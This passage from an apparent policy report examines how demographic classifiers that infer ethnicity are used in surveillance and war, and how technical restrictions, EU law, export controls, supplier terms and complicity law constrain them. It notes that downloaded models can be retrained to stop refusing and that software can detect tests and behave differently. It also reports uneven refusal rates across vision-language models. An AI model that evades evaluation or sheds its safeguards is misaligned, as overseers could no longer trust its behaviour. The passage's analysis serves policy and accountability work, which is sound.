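The overall averages are equal, so the LEACE guarantee holds. But an official who looks only at flagged people can still tell the groups apart, because flagged members of A average 5 and flagged members of B average 2. Making the groups equal in every row would require cleared and flagged people to have the same average, so the number would no longer help to distinguish cleared people from flagged ones.

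He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the attribute is associated with the system's task. They also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models, and found that this kind of leakage remained in all four. In a war in which one ethnic group is over-represented among suspects, a supplier who checked only the overall averages could therefore miss this leakage.

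Researchers have also developed methods to defeat nonlinear classifiers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested several on tweets labelled by race, using dialect as a proxy, and on short biographies labelled by gender. After the best earlier methods were applied, classifiers could still detect the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's own method brought accuracy close to chance but made the embeddings less useful for other tasks. This loss was larger when the data were skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were not. Data on suspects in an ethnic conflict may well be skewed in this way.

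The theory of concept erasure is less settled for nonlinear classifiers than for linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called this "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a method with guarantees and notes that earlier methods offered only limited assurance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much other information can survive perfect erasure, but its method requires knowing the distribution of the embeddings, which may be hard to estimate from limited data.

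Even perfect erasure would protect people only from someone who has only the altered embeddings. A hospital could use it before sharing patients' data with another hospital, but an army that owns the cameras can run the original model on the original photographs. The supplier also needs group labels to set up the eraser, so it must record some people's ethnicity before it can remove ethnicity from the embeddings.

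### Altering stored face templates

A face recognition system stores an embedding, called a template, for each enrolled person. Anyone who steals or receives these templates can try to classify those people by attributes such as sex and ethnicity. Engineers have therefore designed templates that are meant to hide these attributes but still identify the person.

Early schemes for hiding traits such as sex in facial data were weaker than they seemed. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) tested two of the best and could still infer sex with up to about 90% accuracy, using a fairly small set of labelled faces.

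Öztürk and colleagues' method, TEMPER, shortens the template and trains it against a classifier that predicts the attribute. The training favours templates for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, while keeping two templates of the same person about as similar as before. Without this second requirement, the easiest solution would be to give everybody the same template, which would also hide their identities.

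The table compares TEMPER with the best earlier method at a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. The last column gives the share of same-person pairs that the system correctly accepts.

| Attribute hidden | Method | Balanced accuracy of the best classifier | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original template | 96.0% for sex, 90.0% for ethnicity | 97.6% |
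| Sex | Best earlier method | At most 52.5% | 76.7% |
| Sex | TEMPER | At most 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Ethnicity | Best earlier method | At most 27.5% | 20.8% |
| Ethnicity | TEMPER | At most 27.5% | 79.6% |

At these rates, a checkpoint using the original templates would turn away 24 of every 1,000 people who showed their own card. Hiding ethnicity with TEMPER would raise that to 204, which few armies would accept. At a milder setting, the system accepted 95.0% of same-person pairs, and ethnicity classifiers were 36.2% accurate, compared with 25% from guessing. But classifiers trained on photographs more like those in the test were 53.4% accurate at this setting. None of the settings retested with such classifiers kept accuracy within the 27.5% limit.

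A buyer should also be wary of a vendor's own tests, which can make a restriction look more effective than it is. In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used during training scored no more than 51.8% for sex, but a classifier that the researchers trained afterwards scored at least 62.2% on the same templates.

Some leakage is unavoidable. If a template identifies a man and a register lists his ethnicity, anyone with access to both can learn his ethnicity. Öztürk and colleagues show mathematically that a template which always identifies a person cannot be independent of that person's fixed attributes. Red Wolf is an extreme case because its database reportedly holds only Palestinians. Any correct match therefore shows that the person is Palestinian, however well the template hides ethnicity.

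In these tests, hiding attributes also narrowed the differences in false match rates between groups, though it increased the number of people the system failed to recognise.

### Refusals by model providers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to decline requests to classify people, and this can work well for direct requests. *The Model Hears You* (2025) tested an audio version of GPT-4 with voice clips from speakers in seven ethnic categories. The researchers asked for the speaker's ethnicity in three scenarios, including a dispute over a school dress code, and the model refused every time.

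Other models and other kinds of request give much less consistent results. *VISTA* (2026) tested six vision-language models with questions about people in photographs, though not specifically about their ethnicity. GPT-4o-mini refused at most 1.6% of questions about any group, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49% of questions about Middle Eastern people and 65% of those about Asian people. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that models refused requests to alter a face more often when the requests named Asian or Hispanic identities than when they named Black or White ones. The refusal rate also depended on which collection the photographs came from.

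Models seem to refuse less often when asked to classify names. In Dasanaike's later tests, 30 of 35 models outperformed the standard surname-and-address method in all four American states he tested, which they could not have done if they had often refused. A provider cannot easily tell which requests are harmful, because a researcher studying voter turnout and an official compiling a list of people to arrest could send the same request.

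Eleven of those 30 models can be downloaded. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI was able to ban the user who wanted help with a warning system for Uyghur travellers because the requests passed through its service. If the user had run a downloaded model, its developer would probably never have known about the requests.

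Some users cannot get the best performance from downloaded models, because the larger ones need expensive hardware. No model with fewer than 100 billion parameters beat a stronger version of the surname method that also uses first and middle names. But the tiny model trained on 1,200 labels came within a few points of that method in Florida, so a user who can tolerate some extra errors does not need a larger model.

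### What a ban would cost auditors

A complete ban on demographic classifiers would also hinder auditors, who need group labels to check other systems for discrimination. Wei and colleagues, for instance, used the FairFace classifier to audit image generators. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* used FairFace's labelled photographs to test vision-language models for racial and gender stereotypes about healthcare workers.

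Refusals also hinder auditors. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models often refused to answer earlier bias tests. In its own test, researchers ask a model for something harmless, such as a story, and supply a photograph as information about the user. No model refused, and the researchers could compare the stories that different users received. This approach can show whether a chatbot treats people differently, but an auditor comparing false positives at a checkpoint still needs to know which drivers belong to group B.

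An auditor could infer the drivers' ethnicity with a classifier, but its errors would make the disparity look smaller. In the earlier example, the system wrongly flagged 5.5% of civilians in group B and 0.5% of the others. If a sample has equal numbers from each group and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the false positive rate among people it labels "group B" would be 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 5.0%. Among the rest, the rate would be 1.0%. The elevenfold gap would therefore look fivefold, or only twofold if the classifier were right 70% of the time.

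Dasanaike found this effect in real data. Errors in the standard American method made racial gaps in voter turnout and neighbourhood income look smaller than they were, and labels from language models gave more accurate estimates. A more accurate classifier is therefore more useful for auditing, but it would also be more useful for persecution.

The audit proposed earlier, which asks a random sample of people for their ethnicity, avoids most of these errors. But it would record the ethnicity of 4,000 civilians, more than three times the number of labels that Dasanaike's tiny model needed, so someone could train a classifier on the answers. Controlling who holds the answers therefore matters more than keeping the sample small.

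### Soldiers, police departments and states

How well all these measures work depends on who is trying to get around them. A soldier with a locked phone app cannot retrain its model. If the app has no ethnic label, the soldier can still judge people by their faces and surnames, but cannot use the app to search a month of footage for everyone in one group. Removing the label would therefore prevent much casual misuse.

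Police departments usually buy what vendors sell. The 12 Chinese projects whose tenders required Uyghur recognition relied on suppliers who could provide it. If no supplier had offered the feature, each department would have needed engineers, labelled faces and someone to maintain the software. Labelling a few thousand faces is not very difficult, but some departments would probably not have built the feature themselves.

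A buyer who gets around a restriction on demographic classification is likely to leave evidence, such as a contract for labelled faces, training files or an altered configuration. That evidence would make it hard for officials on trial for persecution to claim that the ethnic label was a standard feature nobody had requested. However, outsiders would first have to obtain the records, and much of what is known about Xinjiang came from leaks.

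A capable state can bypass all of these measures. It can download a model, train a new classification layer on photographs from its own registers, and run it on its own computers, where no provider can block its use. Losing a foreign supplier might delay this work, but probably not for long.

A state may not need a demographic classifier if it can sort people through official records or by choosing whom to watch, as the authorities in Xinjiang, Hebron and Gaza can.

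## Rules and liability for those who build, sell and buy the systems

A capable state can bypass every technical restriction, so limits on demographic classifiers also depend on rules for the people who use, sell and buy them. The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit ban on their use.

### Europe's ban on inferring race

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the Act has forbidden companies and public bodies to market, put into service or use systems that infer race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs from biometric data. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the text, which includes several phrases that narrow the ban.

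| Wording | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|
| "categorise individually natural persons" | Estimating the ethnic make-up of a crowd without labelling anyone in it |
| "based on their biometric data" | Guessing ethnicity from names, clothing or social media activity |
| "deduce or infer their race" | Sorting people by sex or age |
| "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" | Some police uses, though the text is unclear about which |

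According to the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, software that claims to infer race from a voice is illegal, but software that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. A camera that reports "dark skin" could serve much the same purpose as one that reports "Black". But the ban in the guidelines depends on what a system is designed to infer, so a vendor who used skin colour as a disguised race label would still risk a fine.

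The list also omits ethnic origin, which EU data protection law names alongside race. European courts have nonetheless treated ethnic discrimination as a form of racial discrimination, as in the case of the Chechen lawyer at the Russian checkpoint. A vendor would therefore have a weak argument that the list doesn't cover "Uyghur" because it is an ethnicity.

The law-enforcement exception is the hardest part to interpret. It covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. The second phrase could let police use any race classifier they like, or only let them sort material they already hold, such as seized photographs. The Act's preamble supports the narrower reading, because its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also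 supports it, because it lists biometric categorisation for law enforcement among the things the Act prohibits, and none of that would be prohibited if the exception covered all police use.

Under the narrow reading, a live alert for members of group B would be illegal, but a police force might still argue that labelling a month of stored street footage by ethnicity is only filtering a dataset. A separate EU directive on police data forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, and would be the better basis for challenging the labelling.

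The Act exempts purely military, defence and national security systems, so if an army and a city police force bought the same checkpoint software, the ban would cover only the police. The ban applies only to systems marketed or used in the EU, so it does not stop a European company from making a race classifier and selling it only outside the EU. Amnesty International criticised the lack of an export ban when the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024.

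A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, did not relax the ban on inferring race. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two new bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and the other on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The change most relevant to demographic classifiers is a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, reported in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which should make it easier for auditors to compare error rates between groups. The amendment also postpones the duties on many "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028, including those on biometric classifiers of sensitive traits that the Act permits.

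### What export controls have achieved

The United States has tried to restrict supply by blacklisting companies. In October 2019 its Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List because of repression in Xinjiang. Eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, and the rest were police and government bodies. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to anyone on the list. The department later added others, including the camera maker Tiandy in 2022 and five Hikvision subsidiaries in 2023. In December 2021 the US Treasury also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, citing its software for recognising Uyghurs.

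A listing limits what a company can buy from American suppliers but not what it can sell to the Chinese police. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024, so the listing did not cripple it, though it might have grown faster otherwise. The China Project found that the company was still selling cameras that could recognise Uyghurs, with chips from the American firm Nvidia. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share offering by about two weeks, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million.

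There is some evidence that the listings had an effect in Xinjiang. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that Hikvision had ended its contracts there through the five subsidiaries that the United States had listed the year before. The listings may have made the work too costly, but the contracts might have ended anyway, and the police could presumably keep using equipment they already had.

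Controls on chips and cameras may slow the building of large camera networks, but they cannot stop someone from training an ethnicity classifier on a laptop.

The EU controls the product more directly. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets national authorities require an export licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or IHL. Exporters must tell the authorities if their own checks reveal such a use. However, the definition is limited to items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it may not cover checkpoint cameras that drivers can see. Under guidelines the Commission issued in October 2024, face recognition software may qualify if it can analyse stored video, but it does not qualify automatically.

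Amnesty International reported in 2020 that three European companies had sold surveillance technology to China, including a French firm that supplied face recognition to the Shanghai police. Those sales came before the 2021 rules. There are no good public figures on how many exports of face-analysis software the rules have prevented, so it is hard to say whether they work.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a state to authorise an arms transfer if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or crimes against humanity. The treaty covers conventional weapons such as tanks, missiles and rifles, along with their ammunition and parts, so it probably does not cover software that compiles a target list on an ordinary server.

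### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A supplier can also set limits in its terms of service. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud service, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

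Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. But the company had not discovered the surveillance on its own. Its earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith said the company had respected its customer's privacy and examined its own business records instead of the stored data. A supplier that doesn't look at what its customer stores will usually have to rely on journalists or whistleblowers to learn about such surveillance.

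Microsoft's withdrawal may have had little practical effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. But the withdrawal showed that a large company could drop part of a military contract over surveillance, which makes it harder for competitors to claim they have no choice.

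### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024. The contract terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance.

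The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) sets out the government's reasons. A memorandum cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its safeguards. It also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested the conversation had been a misunderstanding. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

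Two courts reached different results under different statutes.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was retaliating for criticism and had no real basis to fear sabotage | Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from working as the department needed, whatever the company's motives |

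The judges also described Anthropic's power over its customer differently. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that the company builds restrictions into the model through training, and that these had stopped Claude from carrying out some government users' requests. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company may shape how each new version behaves without being able to monitor or switch off a version it has delivered.

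The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being called a security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued from three earlier cases that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

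Even if Anthropic wins, its terms will do little about demographic classification in war. They prohibit mass surveillance of Americans but not of Pakistanis or Palestinians, and lethal autonomous warfare but not decision-support systems such as Maven. Other suppliers may accept fewer limits, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many to choose from. Companies can also change their terms at any time. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI revised its policy to permit some defence work, then added assurances about autonomous weapons after a public backlash. Such limits are most useful when several suppliers share them and the buyer cannot easily build a substitute.

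### Legal review before an army buys

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. States do not have to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to carry them out regularly.

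A gun that fires on anyone with a suspicion score above 60 is clearly a weapon, but it is less clear whether Article 36 covers the scoring software when a soldier decides whether to fire. On a narrow view, software that only informs people is like a map or a pair of binoculars, which nobody reviews as a weapon. Klonowska has defended a broader view, that software becomes part of a means or method of warfare when an army relies on it to decide whom to attack. The broader view fits the purpose of the rule better, because a badly chosen threshold can lead to as many civilian deaths as a badly chosen bomb. But even this view would not clearly cover a classifier that soldiers use only to register or detain people.

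Reviewers could reject a system whose only function was to select people by ethnicity for attack. Most demographic classifiers also have lawful uses, such as warning that a target may be a child, so reviewers would more often approve them with conditions. Suppose reviewers approve a system at a threshold of 60, where it flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 are civilians. A commander then lowers the threshold to 50 by changing one line in a settings file, and the system flags 2,000 people, of whom 600 are civilians. The software is the same, but the share of civilians has tripled from 10% to 30%, so the approval should not carry over.

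The system may also change without anyone intending it. SIPRI warns that software which learns from feedback can come to reflect its users' preferences, so it may send more targets from one group to a unit that mostly approves such targets. Even a fixed model becomes less reliable when people flee their homes and the training data no longer fit. SIPRI recommends that states build up their own expertise on bias for procurement. A buyer with that expertise could require the vendor to report error rates for each group, keep logs and allow fresh tests during a war, and these terms are far easier to obtain before paying.

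### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed new rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

Several governments have raised bias in these talks. Nine countries, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, said in a joint statement quoted by SIPRI that systems based on data reproduce existing inequalities. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that included measures to reduce unintended bias. But SIPRI noted in 2025 that the documents adopted at the end of CCW meetings did not reflect the issue. A rule on bias would also have limited reach, because states in these debates usually mean unintended bias. It might require an army to fix software that mistakes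 migrant workers for fighters, but not cover software the army has deliberately set to look for an ethnic group.

The ICRC and many states favour a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, whatever traits the weapons use. Other proposals would allow such attacks but restrict the types of target, the area and the duration, and require human control. A ban would be easier to apply to demographic classification, because nobody would have to prove that a target profile depended on ethnicity.

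The review conference of November 2026 was supposed to decide what would follow these discussions. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), drawing on The Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states wanted a new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a treaty within a year. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the talks ended early on 21 November. Because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The instrument has no settled content and may not be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

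The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks in the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Those treaties bind only the states that join, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out decision-support systems such as Lavender.

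### Why compliance is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and photograph their silos, but software is easier to hide. A layer that sorts face embeddings into four ethnic groups takes up only about eight kilobytes, far less than a photograph, and an army could delete it before an inspection and restore it the same afternoon. Removing the step in which a person approves each target can be just as easy.

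Inspectors could instead test how the system behaves. They might submit records for 1,000 invented travellers twice, first with a surname and home district typical of group A, then with ones typical of group B, keeping everything else the same. If the system flagged 180 of them only as members of B and 20 only as members of A, it would clearly be treating the groups differently, even without an ethnicity field. But the result would apply only to the version tested. Software can also be written to detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only there.

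Inspectors can partly address this problem with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so inspectors can check whether the army is still running the version they tested. They would need access to the army's computers in wartime, which few states would allow. They would also have to watch for a second system running alongside the approved one, and the fingerprint does not show what soldiers do to the people the system flags.

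Investigating after an attack may be more realistic. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft proposes that states disclose their algorithms for reviews of strikes, and that independent investigators have binding access, as in civil aviation. Logs of scores, thresholds and approvals would be more useful to investigators than the model alone, because they would show what the officer saw and how long the decision took. The comparison with aviation is limited, because airlines and governments all want to know why an aircraft crashed, while an army that killed civilians may prefer that nobody finds out. Suppliers and buyers could still agree to keep protected logs without waiting for a treaty, and prosecutors could later demand them.

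### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

An engineer who works far from any fighting can still be guilty under international criminal law of aiding and abetting a war crime, meaning helping someone else commit it. One precedent is the Zyklon B case of 1946, in which a British military court sentenced two German businessmen to death for supplying the poison gas used at Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that they knew the gas was being used to kill people, but not that they wanted anyone to die.

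The international tribunals of the 1990s and 2000s developed that case law into a standard based on knowledge, which they regarded as customary law. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that it assists the crime. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test, covering people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. In *Bemba et al.* (2016), a case about bribed witnesses, the court's trial judges held that knowing one's conduct will help is not enough.

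In January, a hypothetical company sells the checkpoint software to a foreign army with the ethnicity feature switched on. Human rights groups have warned that such features invite persecution, but nobody has accused this army of anything. In June, a UN report describes soldiers at the army's checkpoints shooting civilians whom the software had labelled "group B". The company's executives discuss the report. In July, they ship an update that makes the label more accurate, because the contract requires it and they want to be paid.

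| Question | January sale | July update |
|---|---|---|
| Did the executives know they were assisting a crime? | No, since they had only general warnings | Very probably |
| Did they act in order to facilitate it? | No | Probably not, if they only wanted the money |
| Guilty under the knowledge standard? | No | Yes, if the update had a substantial effect on later killings |
| Guilty under Article 25(3)(c)? | No | Probably not without further evidence |

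An email promising to help the army "clear" a district, or a bonus for each member of group B the system found, might also be evidence of purpose. Carrying on as normal after a warning is weaker evidence, but judges may infer purpose from it if the company made a special effort to help, such as adjusting the feature to address soldiers' complaints that too many people were getting through.

Another provision of the Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d), reduces the gap between the two standards. To be guilty under it, someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the court convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga on this basis, partly for his role in supplying weapons for an attack on a village. A prosecutor would probably charge the July update under this provision, and would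 have to prove that the soldiers were acting on a common plan, not each on their own initiative, and that the contribution was significant.

The company's best defence could be that the update made no difference. That may be true if identity cards already stated people's ethnicity, since the soldiers would hardly have needed the software. But the update made a large difference if the label was their only quick way to pick out members of group B. The company's sales material would also weaken this defence, because a vendor that has advertised how much time the feature saves cannot easily argue in court that it was useless.

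Liability also depends on the crime, since a discriminatory identity check would not by itself be an international crime. To be complicit in genocide, a helper must at least know that the killers intend to destroy the group. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide against the Kurds, because there was not enough evidence that he knew of the genocidal intent. The executives in the example might likewise know about killings without knowing that the army intended to destroy group B.

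The International Criminal Court can try only people, but some national courts can also try companies. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that the cement company Lafarge could face charges of complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria, and that an accomplice need not share the perpetrators' aims.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use Lavender and the Gospel to argue that judges should adapt the rules on accomplices and commanders to decision-support systems. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of what they knew or intended. It would be easier to enforce against the executives, but it would treat the January sale and the July update alike, so a company would have no reason to stop after a warning. Rules for commanders are of little use against suppliers because they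 apply to people who control the forces committing the crimes.

### When one state assists another

Governments can also be suppliers. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another state break international law is responsible for that help if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for it to commit. The ICJ accepted in 2007 that this rule is customary law. Suppose a ministry, not a company, had sent the July update after reading the UN report. Shooting civilians is unlawful for every state, so the second condition would be met. It would not be met if the only breach concerned a treaty that the supplying state had never joined.

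States disagree about the first condition. The text requires knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must intend to facilitate the unlawful act. Governments that export arms prefer this stricter test, under which they would rarely be responsible for what their customers do. A middle view is that a state that knows for certain how the buyer will use its help cannot credibly deny intending to facilitate that use. On that view, the ministry would be responsible for the July update but probably not for the January sale.

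A private company's sale is not automatically an act of the state where the company is based. If the ministry only failed to stop the company's update, other rules would be more relevant, including the duty to prevent genocide. But granting an export licence is a state's own act, and doing so after the UN report could count as assistance.

When a state commits certain serious breaches of international law, other states must not help maintain the results. The ICJ applied this rule in its 2024 advisory opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, where it said that all states must not aid or assist in maintaining the situation created by Israel's unlawful presence. A government would struggle to reconcile that duty with supplying face recognition for checkpoints that protect settlements in Hebron, even if the software matched every face correctly and had no ethnicity feature.
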